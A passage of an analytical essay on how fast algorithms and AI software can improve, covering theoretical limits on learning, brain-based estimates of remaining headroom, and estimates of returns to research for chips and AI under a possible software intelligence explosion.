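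| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with about a trillion items, because a better algorithm's advantage grows with the size of the problem. Replacing n steps with log₂ n steps saves a factor of 2 when n is 4 and a factor of 4 when n is 16. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with scale, though the evidence for this comes from experiments rather than a proof.

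Rates of improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the algorithm families barely improved at any problem size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The families that improved fastest usually began with a method whose work grew exponentially, which was later replaced by one whose work grew far more slowly. Such progress can end abruptly. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced the work of building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, from exponential to n³. Two other researchers reduced it to n log n in the same year, and by 2021 nobody had found an exact method with slower growth.

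The share of known algorithm families that researchers improved also fell in the decades after the 1970s, when it was 34%. Sherry and Thompson suggest three possible reasons: some methods were already optimal, the remaining improvements were harder to find, and researchers may have moved to approximate methods. Progress slowed, for example, on the maximum-flow problem, which is to find how much traffic a network can carry. Hardesty (2010) reports in *Fundamental algorithm gets first improvement in 10 years* that researchers used to find faster methods for it once or twice a year.

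Progress in linear programming seems to have slowed too. An undated draft of the survey, Sherry and Thompson's *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Between about 2001 and 2020, linear programming software improved only 9-fold. The 43,000-fold gain comes from a single problem, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is very large.

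In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) predicted the same pattern across computing. Once transistors stop shrinking, they expected gains from software, algorithms and chip design to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns as researchers explore each computation more thoroughly. That is a reasonable default for AI as well. But the survey of algorithm families covers only methods that guarantee an exact answer, and neural network training has no such guarantee. We therefore can't use the survey to determine whether learning belongs with the families that stopped improving or with those that improved enormously.

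### Why nobody has proved a minimum for learning

The sorting proof relies on an exact definition of the right answer and a list of permitted operations. Training has neither, because nobody can define exactly what it means to be good at writing or research, and a developer may use any computation that helps. Theory does set limits on the loss a model can reach and on the data and computation it needs, but these limits differ greatly in strength.

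#### Loss

A language model's loss has a proven minimum, which is the entropy of the text, a measure of its unpredictability. This minimum is the irreducible loss in the scaling laws. For example, if two words are equally likely to come next, the best possible model gives each a probability of one half, and its average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. A model that gives one word 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20.

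Theory doesn't give a value for the irreducible loss. The published figures come from fitted curves, and the true value depends on the text, how the tokenizer splits it and how much of the preceding text the model can use. This loss limits only how well a model can predict text. A model trained with a program that checks its answers can become better at mathematics than the people who wrote its training text.

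#### Data

If the amount of information to be learned is known, theory gives a minimum for the data needed. For example, if a table assigns "yes" or "no" at random to each of a million names, a learner that has seen half of it knows those answers and can only guess the rest. It gets 75% right on average across the whole table, however much compute it uses. More generally, finding the right one of M equally likely possibilities takes log₂ M bits of information. If each example supplies at most b bits, the learner needs at least (log₂ M)/b examples, by the same counting argument as for sorting.

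But most useful knowledge has patterns that a random table lacks. Grammar, arithmetic and physics connect many facts, so a good learner can work out most of them from a few. Nobody knows how many bits a capable model has to take in, and the formula can't be evaluated without that number.

Even if the minimum amount of data needed for training were known, it would imply only a tiny minimum for compute. If Chinchilla had needed all 1.4 trillion of its training tokens, reading them would have taken at least 1.4 × 10¹² operations, one per token. The actual training run used 5.9 × 10²³ operations, about 400 billion times as many.

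#### Computation

Some learning problems seem to need much more computation than the amount of data they require would suggest. In one such problem, the learner must find a secret set of positions in strings of 1,000 bits. Each string's label shows whether those positions contain an odd number of 1s, but a tenth of the labels are wrong. A few thousand examples contain enough information to identify the set, but with every known method, the computation needed grows almost exponentially with the length of the string. If all the labels were right, ordinary algebra would find the set in about a billion steps.

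Some encryption methods rely on this problem being hard, but nobody has proved that it is. Even a proof would have little bearing on language, because people don't write text to hide its patterns. No known theorem settles whether a model as good as today's best could be trained with a millionth of the compute.

### The argument from the brain

Without a theorem that sets the limit, the usual evidence for large remaining gains is how efficiently people learn. Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so becoming an expert by age 30 takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than twice Chinchilla's training compute and about a hundredth of Forethought's figure for the largest current runs.

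People also learn from far fewer words than language models do. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on how close the brain comes to physical limits, estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words in a long life, while GPT-3's training text had about 100 billion. The estimate for people is very generous, because it assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. Chinchilla's training text had roughly a trillion words, several thousand times as many.

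The brain's learning and Chinchilla's training use similar amounts of compute in very different ways. Davidson and Houlden count the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, as parameters, and they assume one data point per second. The 6 × N × D rule then gives

6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is almost exactly Chinchilla's total, but the brain has about 1,400 times as many parameters and 1,400 times fewer data points.

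#### Evolution as earlier training

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP excludes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the newborn's brain. If evolution is counted as the equivalent of a model's main training run, a human lifetime is more like the short post-training that follows.

One reply is that evolution can pass on very little information. Davidson and Houlden put the limit of the human genome at about 10⁹ bits, though three billion letters at two bits each would give 6 × 10⁹. With 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain, either figure is too small for genes to specify the strength of each connection. Genes can only encode a way of learning and some useful starting points. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that this way of learning also works for reading, abstract mathematics and string theory, none of which mattered to our ancestors'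 survival.

This reply works for the resources needed to train a model, since a developer who knew the brain's method could reuse it for every new model. It doesn't address the resources needed to find the method. Evolution needed a very long search, and the brain's existence doesn't show that researchers could find the method in a short one.

#### Uncertain estimates of the brain's computation

Nobody can measure the brain's FLOP directly. *Brain Efficiency* estimates 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, based on about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that are each active about once every two seconds, with each activation counted as one to ten simple operations. The essay also mentions a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that gives a much wider range, which the essay describes as too wide.

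If a synapse does something more complicated than a few multiplications, the brain's true computing rate could be far higher. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, thirty years of learning would take 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as the largest current training runs. The brain would then be more efficient than those models only to the extent that people are still more capable.

#### Different tasks and different data

People and language models also learn different things. A language model picks up dozens of languages and facts from every field, while a human expert knows one field well and can cook, drive and recognise faces. People learn from much more than words, too. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a person's senses deliver around 10¹⁵ bits in a lifetime, whereas GPT-3's training text contained about 10¹² bits. People therefore use about a thousand times more data than GPT-3 when it is measured in bits, although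 they use fewer words.

Much sensory data is repetitive, and people who are born blind still learn to speak, so the extra data probably explains only part of the difference. A learner can also make up for scarce data with more computation. EfficientZero, an AI system that plays Atari video games, reached human level after the equivalent of two hours of play, but it simulated a huge number of moves internally. The brain is therefore good evidence that a learner can manage with much less text, but weaker evidence that it can manage with much less computation.

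### An estimate of 13 orders of magnitude

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) used the argument from the brain to estimate that better software could increase effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), with a range of 9 to 17. They call their work a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions.

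The estimate adds the gap between a future AI model and human learning to the gap between human learning and the best possible learning. For the first gap, they needed the training compute of a model that doesn't exist yet. They assumed that "GPT-6" would exceed GPT-4 by as large a factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which gives 10²⁹ FLOP. They also assumed that each of its operations would be as useful as one of the brain's. Human learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gap is

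10²⁹ / 10²⁴ = 10⁵, or 5 orders of magnitude

The figure of 10²⁹ FLOP is a guess from early 2025, not an estimate of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later. It is also about 1,000 times Forethought's later figure for the largest current runs.

They used Davidson's then-unpublished estimate of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for the gap beyond human learning. Adding the two gaps gives 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13. Six months later, Davidson and Houlden published an itemised list of possible improvements on human learning.

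| Possible improvement on human learning | Assumed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 |
| Only relevant data, with no time spent on other subjects | 3 to 10 |
| Better explanations and demonstrations | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best features of different people's brains | 3 to 10 |
| A better basic learning method | 3 to 30 |
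| Sharing thoughts directly instead of through language | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and that some items overlapped, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Overlap is a serious problem for this kind of list. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, multiplying the separate gains overstated the total almost threefold, even though those gains had been measured.

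The largest item depends on applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. With 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points, the law predicts a loss about 1.25 above the minimum. A model with the best balance of size and data would reach the same loss with

5.4 × 10¹⁹ / 1.25^6.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is nearly 50,000 times less than the brain's 6 × 10²³, close to the saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden report. But the same calculation implies that the brain is only as capable as a language model trained on 1/45,000 of Chinchilla's compute, which would be very weak. People are far more capable than that, so the law doesn't describe how the brain learns. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different scaling law. More data might still help a brain-like learner a great deal, but we can't use this scaling law to estimate how much.

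#### How the total changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect in orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Gap to human learning | Gap beyond it | Total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 5 | 4–12 | 9–17 | 13 |
| Future model uses 10²⁸ FLOP | 4 | 4–12 | 8–16 | 12 |
| Future model uses 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 4–12 | 6–14 | 10 |
| Brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 3 | 4–12 | 7–15 | 11 |
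| Human learning is already as efficient as possible | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Assuming a larger future model increases the estimated room for improvement, because it implies that AI will still be very inefficient when it reaches human level. If better algorithms allow a much smaller model to reach that level first, developers will already have used up part of the estimated 13 orders of magnitude of improvement.

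Davidson and Houlden changed several assumptions at once. They used 10²⁸ FLOP for an AI system that can replace human AI researchers, and allowed for an error of two orders of magnitude either way. With their range of 4 to 10 for the second gap, the total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

The last row of the table is close to the view in *Brain Efficiency*, which finds no evidence that the brain learns inefficiently for a system of its size and power. But that essay takes as given the brain's experience of about 10 billion moments in a lifetime, and the first three items on Davidson and Houlden's list concern better or more plentiful experience. It also leaves aside the methods of thinking that people learn. Even if the brain is close to the best possible learner under its own constraints, an AI system that doesn't share them could learn more efficiently.

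#### More capability or less compute

The 13 orders of magnitude are easy to misread because Davidson and Houlden's own range describes how much more capable a model could become with a fixed amount of compute. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the reduction in compute needed for a fixed capability, and Davidson and Houlden think the room for that reduction could be much smaller.

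A simple calculation supports them. Cutting 10²⁹ FLOP by 13 orders of magnitude leaves 10¹⁶, about 1/27 of what AlexNet needed in 2012. A single Rubin GPU could do that many 8-bit operations in less than a second. Training a human-level AI system from scratch in that time seems very implausible, even with perfect software. The estimate therefore shouldn't be used to predict how little compute today's capabilities will eventually need.

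#### Comparison with chips

For hardware, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow about 2 orders of magnitude of improvement within current chip technology, based on the roughly 200-fold limit that Ho and colleagues calculated, and about 6 near the Landauer limit. On these figures, software has far more room to improve than chips, but the software estimate is less reliable because most of it consists of guesses about systems that nobody has built. The chip estimates start from measured energies and known physics, and their main uncertainty is which technologies engineers can make practical.

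Having more room to improve also doesn't mean that software will keep improving for much longer than chips. An improvement of 13 orders of magnitude would take 30 years at 2.7-fold a year, or 13 years at 10-fold a year. The 200-fold improvement left for chips would take about 15 years at 40% a year. If software improves 10-fold a year, it could reach its limit at about the same time as chips.

Davidson and Houlden see the size of their estimate as a reason to doubt it, because it is much larger than any past efficiency gain. Even the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models is only 4.3 orders of magnitude.

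### Data as an earlier limit

Developers may run short of good data long before their algorithms reach any such ceiling. The Chinchilla results suggest using about 20 tokens per parameter. With D tokens, the best model then has D/20 parameters, and its training compute is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

The 240 trillion tokens in Common Crawl would be enough for a run of 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 170 times the largest current runs. Because compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, the best tenth of the archive would be enough for only 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the size of those runs. A 10²⁹ FLOP model like the one in the estimate above would need about 580 trillion tokens, more than twice the whole archive. Developers can repeat data, buy it or have AI models write it, so these figures aren't strict limits. But they help explain why Forethought thinks data shortages are already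 reducing the gains from larger pre-training runs.

In a September 2026 essay, Forethought argues that data shortages would slow AI progress without stopping it. The essay is about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each improvement helps them make the next one faster. Forethought considers whether these systems would run out of data of the same kind as before, higher-quality data, or data that covers new skills.

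Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem. It argues that better algorithms get the same result from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse one dataset in many experiments. The first part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because Forethought says elsewhere in its essay that it is unclear how much less data language models need than they used to. Much of the measured progress also came from selecting better data, which a developer can't keep doing with a fixed supply of text.

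Forethought worries more about the quality of training data. Until now, developers have mostly collected skills that people already have, by filtering web pages, paying experts for demonstrations, or setting AI systems to rebuild software that people wrote. Once AI systems are better than the best experts, developers will need better examples than any that exist. They could, for instance, have an AI system think about a problem for a long time and then train the next model on the result. Forethought thinks this is possible but harder.

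A lack of training data for new skills could also limit algorithmic efficiency. Current models can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it. The system could write its own training material, but that takes compute and often works less well than human writing. Forethought calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

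Forethought argues mainly that these obstacles would lengthen every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose that successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If scarce data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still accelerates. Forethought expects the effects to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of the whole process. It is less confident about the period before AI systems can do AI research on their own, when it thinks a lack of suitable data could cause significant delays.

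The conclusion depends on data slowing each improvement by the same factor. If data caused no delay for the first improvement, but made the second take 1.5 times as long and the third 2.25 times as long, each would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought gives no measurements that would rule this out. The factor is most likely to stay constant in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer with far less computation than it needs to find one. In fields where checking takes an expert's judgement or years of waiting, the factor could keep rising as AI systems move further beyond the best human examples.

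## How much research each doubling has taken

Chips will eventually reach physical limits, and algorithms may reach a limit that nobody can locate yet. Either trend could slow much sooner if each doubling took more research than the one before. Algorithms depend on new ideas, and chips also needed a growing supply of them.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For most of that time, chipmakers still had plenty of physical room to shrink transistors, but they needed more and more researchers to keep shrinking them at the same pace.

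### Counting the researchers behind Moore's Law

In a working paper of the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity, the proportional improvement in a technology per unit of research effort. They measured improvement by the number of transistors on a processor, which they assumed doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the ordinary version of Moore's Law. They give this growth as 35% a year, which is the continuous rate (ln 2 / 2 = 0.347) and compounds to 41% over a full year.

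To measure research effort, they collected the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the firms could have hired with that money, whether they spent it on salaries or on equipment. If firms have to hire less talented people as they expand, those people add less to the total because they earn less.

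Research effort measured this way rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. Since transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, research productivity fell 18-fold. Those 43 years contain 21.5 doublings, so each doubling took on average about 14% more researchers than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14).

### The Jones model

The economist Charles Jones, one of the paper's co-authors, proposed a model in 1995 that describes this kind of decline:

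(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors per chip or the efficiency of an algorithm. The left side is A's proportional growth rate. I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth rate forever. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate the same researchers can achieve. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.

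When A and I both grow at steady rates, the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side has to be constant too. The growth of I^λ must therefore exactly offset the decline of A^(−β), which gives

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of I)

The returns to research, r, are the ratio λ/β, so

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of I)

When yearly research effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate. Each doubling of cumulative effort then brings r doublings of the technology. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the technology four times as good.

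The ratio does not depend on λ separately. Bloom and colleagues normally assume that λ is 1. When they set it to 0.75, they find that research productivity in chips fell by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, but r stays the same because neither growth rate changes.

### Why r = 1 is a threshold when AI does the research

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI algorithms and the number of chips stays fixed. If the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the Jones model becomes

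(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, r is greater than 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is less than 1, growth slows.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with AI systems that each write one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency needs two papers, which one system writes in two months. The same chips can then run two systems, so if the next doubling needs three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If the one after that needs 4.5 papers, four systems write them in just over a month. Each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of ln 2 / ln 1.5 = 1.7. If this pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so some limit must stop the process before then.

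If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, r is 0.63. The first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps doubling.

The threshold for r is exactly 1 only under these simple assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities: how much a 1% rise in AI capability increases research effort, and how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases capability. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of all three is greater than 1. If r is 1.4 and the other two multiply to 0.7, the product is 0.98, so progress would not accelerate on its own.

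### The value of r for chips

Transistor counts grew by 34.7% a year and research effort by 6.8%, so r is 34.7 / 6.8 = 5.1. Bloom and colleagues also counted research effort in other ways, and each gives a different value of r.

| What counts as research effort | Increase, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline measure | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's R&D, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.2 |
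| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and newer makers of memory and other specialised chips | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.2 |
| All R&D of semiconductor firms, with reduced weight for conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel's R&D alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.5 |

Intel's spending is a poor measure of the industry's effort. In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4% of the industry's R&D, so much of its later growth came from taking over work that other firms had done. Without the Intel row, r lies between 4.6 and 7.2.

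The baseline of 5.1 may be slightly too high. The ratio of growth rates equals r only if research effort had been growing at the same 6.8% a year for a long time before 1971. In that case, all earlier research would add up to about 15 years of work at the 1971 level. The integrated circuit was little more than a decade old in 1971, so the true total may well have been smaller. If earlier research amounted to six years of work, cumulative effort rose about 43-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold. That is 5.4 doublings of effort for 21.5 doublings of transistors, or an r of about 4. A range of 4 to 5 is so a reasonable central estimate, with considerable uncertainty on both sides.

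This is a high value compared with the one for the whole American economy, where Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. For chips β is only 0.2, lower than every other estimate they report except one of the two for cotton. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry increased its research effort so fast, not because each step was unusually hard. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand for better chips was strong enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

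### Objections to the chip estimate

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as something that raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose instead of falling. Chips gained transistors about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so each researcher had become about 64,000 times more productive.

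Bloom and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem in their working paper. They call their definition convenient and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is the relevant question for a comparison of doubling times. The objection also doesn't affect r, which compares one growth rate with another and requires no definition of an idea. With β at 0.2, the percentage gain per researcher falls as A^(−0.2) while the number of transistors added per researcher rises as A^0.8, so the 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise can both describe the same history.

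Guzey and colleagues also point out that the definition changes between case studies. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage growth. This inconsistency weakens their claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere, but it doesn't change the result for chips.

The measure of effort is a more serious problem for r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) lists several ways it can go wrong. It may leave out discoveries from neighbouring fields or better research equipment, and it may cover too few researchers or too many. When an industry spends heavily, extra money may also raise the price of research more than the amount. Bloom and colleagues had already addressed part of this. They argue that help from other fields would have made chip researchers look more productive over time, but their measured productivity fell. Effort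 also rose at least 8-fold on all of the alternative measures Bloom and colleagues tried.

Erdil and colleagues also question whether the data show that research effort caused the progress. They tested this on the figures that Bloom and colleagues use for the American economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so smoothly that, for separating β from λ, the 67 yearly observations contain only about as much information as three independent ones. The test could not rule out that λ is 0 (p = 0.13), which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. Erdil and colleagues believe a similar criticism applies to the other cases.

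For chips the statistical evidence is even weaker. Bloom and colleagues assume a constant growth rate, so there are no faster and slower years to compare with changes in research spending. The evidence that research effort mattered has to come from knowledge of the industry. New manufacturing processes require engineers, and chipmakers used the two-year doubling as a target for their research programmes. Because they had this target, they may also have increased spending when the next step looked harder. An r of 4 to 5 is a fair description of how much research accompanied each doubling, but it is less reliable as a prediction of what twice as many researchers would have achieved.

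### The value of r for algorithms

Erdil and colleagues applied the Jones model to five kinds of software. For four of them, the only useful data they had on progress was the average doubling time over a long period. They measured effort as the number of people who had published papers on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of research publications.

One fact cannot determine all the unknowns in the model, so the researchers used a Bayesian method. They started with a wide range of possible values, giving r a 90% chance of lying between 0.03 and 37, and then gave more weight to the values that fitted the observed progress. The fifth case, the chess program Stockfish, had enough data for an ordinary statistical fit.

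| Technology and period | Measure of effort | Growth of efficiency | Growth of effort | Ratio of growth rates | Estimate of r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | R&D spending divided by wages | 35% | 7% | 5.1 | – |
| Image recognition, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 92% | 64% | 1.5 | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 76% | 46% | 1.7 | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
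| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 35% | 8% | 4.2 | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 11% | 7% | 1.5 | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 55% | 23% | 2.4 | 0.8 (0.6 to 1.1) |

The growth rates for the four cases based on authors are continuous yearly rates, calculated from the doubling times and the published ratios. The interval for Stockfish comes from its standard error of 0.15.

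Image recognition is the closest of these cases to modern AI. The training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months, while the number of authors grew at a rate of 64% a year, which compounds to 89% over the year. Progress in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns by trial and error, is measured by how much practice the system needs, which doesn't capture savings in computation.

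SAT solvers are programs that check whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Their r of 3.5 is only a little below the value for chips, so a purely algorithmic field doesn't necessarily have a low r. But the evidence for their rate of progress is indirect. A 2020 study found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues inferred a doubling every two years by assuming that the algorithms had improved at the rate of Moore's Law.

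All the intervals assume that the measure of effort is right. In the four cases based on authors, there is also no way to test whether the model fits, because the estimate already uses the only fact available.

#### What the chess data add

The chess program Stockfish is the best-documented case. Its developers test proposed changes on Fishtest, a shared system. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests completed per day. To measure progress, they took 255 data points on Stockfish's strength and converted them into efficiency using a rule for how much a chess program gains from extra computing speed. Under this rule, a gain of about 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard chess rating, counts as a doubling of efficiency.

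The best fit has β = 0.48 and λ = 0.39. Doubling the number of tests therefore makes progress only about 31% faster, since 2^0.39 = 1.31. The ratio λ/β gives r = 0.83, about a third of the 2.4 from dividing the growth rates.

The two figures differ because the ratio is reliable only when both trends have been growing steadily for a long time. If the number of tests had stayed constant for ten years, for example, the growth of effort would have been zero and the ratio infinite, whatever the true value of r. Stockfish also improved in jumps, the largest in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions.

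Here the data do support a link between effort and progress (p = 0.004). But more people may have run tests when improvements seemed likely, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. Tests per day also measure computing at least as much as human work.

### Language models

Eth and Davidson take these results as evidence that r for AI software is probably above 1. They put the most weight on image recognition, but add that preliminary, unpublished analysis by Epoch AI suggests a value at least as high for language models. They also note that the image recognition data measure the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the threshold of 1 applies to how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can run.

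Cunningham and colleagues collect figures that allow a rough estimate for language models. Total staff at leading AI companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. According to one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of total research effort as an average of the growth rates of its inputs, weighted by spending. With a third of the weight on staff growing 2.5-fold a year and two thirds on computing growing 3.3-fold, effort grows by

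(1/3) × ln 2.5 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 = 1.10

This is a 3.0-fold increase each year. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly algorithmic gain by this number gives r.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if only staff count | r if staff and computing count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
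| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 4-fold (Eth and Davidson) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's best guess for 2026) | 2.5 | 2.1 |

These values are approximate because total staff includes salespeople and lawyers, and the figure for chips includes chips used to serve customers. The staff figures also cover only the last few years, while some of the algorithmic rates go back to 2012. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier years, r was higher then than the table suggests.

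The figure of 4-fold a year combines two estimates. Eth and Davidson start from Ho and colleagues' finding that the compute needed for training halved every eight months. They also cite an informal estimate that the cost of running a language model of given ability has halved about every 3.6 months. They settle on efficiency doubling every six months. Running costs also fell because hardware got cheaper and profit margins shrank, so part of that decline did not come from better algorithms.

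### Two corrections that pull in opposite directions

The first correction raises r. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of 2.7-fold, and research effort grew at the same rate either way, r is 2.3 times as high (ln 10 / ln 2.7). The older 2.7-fold rate was probably too low for AI as a whole, because it covers only pre-training and, as Eth and Davidson point out, leaves out new abilities that nobody can express as a saving in compute.

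The second correction lowers r, because part of the measured gain came from larger training budgets rather than new inventions. Forethought's estimates amount to 14.4 doublings of efficiency with compute growing as it actually did, but only 7.3 with compute held fixed. If we attribute only the gain at fixed compute to research, r falls by about half.

If both corrections apply in full, they almost cancel, since 2.3 × 0.5 is about 1.2. When only staff are counted, r would rise from 1.1 to 1.3. But the size of the second correction is based on pre-training between 2012 and 2023, and nobody has measured whether it also applies to the newer methods behind the 10-fold rate. The first correction alone would make r 2.5, and the second alone would make it about 0.5.

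How much of the second correction to apply depends on what the estimate is for. Researchers deserve some credit for inventing a design that works better at scale, even if the benefit arrived only when budgets grew. The uncorrected value is a reasonable starting point for a forecast in which training compute keeps growing as before. The corrected value is more suitable for a scenario in which AI systems improve their own software on a fixed number of chips, because part of the past gain came from growth in compute, which would have stopped. Whether r is above 1 matters most in that scenario, and it remains uncertain.

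### Have ideas been harder to find in AI than in chips?

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that they have. Each doubling of transistor counts took about 14% more researchers than the one before (r = 5.1), while each doubling of efficiency in image recognition took over 60% more (r = 1.4). Most estimates of r for language models are also well below 5.

But the measures of effort are too different to support a firm conclusion. The chip estimate uses the R&D spending of a whole industry, including firms that later disappeared. The image recognition estimate counts authors who published on both computer vision and deep learning, a group that was new and small in 2012. As with Intel, a narrow measure that starts from a low base grows quickly and makes r look low. If the relevant research effort in image recognition grew by 20% a year instead of 89%, r would be as high as for chips. Using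 Intel's figures alone lowers r for chips to 2.5, just above the top of the interval for image recognition.

The measures of progress differ too. A transistor count follows a single device, while the data on algorithms include switches from one design to another, such as the move from LSTMs to Transformers. A similarly broad history of computing hardware would include the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors. The broader measure should raise the r for algorithms, so it can't explain why their r is lower.

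A fairer comparison would divide AI companies' R&D spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did for chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that outsiders have estimates of this spending for several companies but no series over time.

The faster progress of algorithms therefore does not show that ideas are easier to find in AI. Efficiency in image recognition grew about 2.7 times as fast as transistor counts, but the number of authors grew more than nine times as fast as research effort in chips. Companies and universities can't keep increasing the number of AI researchers at that rate for long. If r is 1.4 and research effort eventually grows only as fast as it did in the chip industry, algorithmic efficiency would double about every seven years, unless AI systems provide the additional research effort needed for faster progress.

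## Whether ideas or computing power for experiments is the scarce input

Extra researchers, human or artificial, speed up progress only if the rest of the research process can keep up. Someone has to think of an improvement, test it by training models with and without it, and then use it in a training run large enough to benefit. A shortage at any step slows the whole process.

The scarce input could be good ideas, experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas) or training compute. These possibilities are hard to tell apart while staff, chips and training runs all grow together, but they would lead to different outcomes if the world's supply of AI chips stopped growing while companies kept hiring.

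| Scarce input | Algorithmic progress if the chip supply stopped growing |
|---|---|
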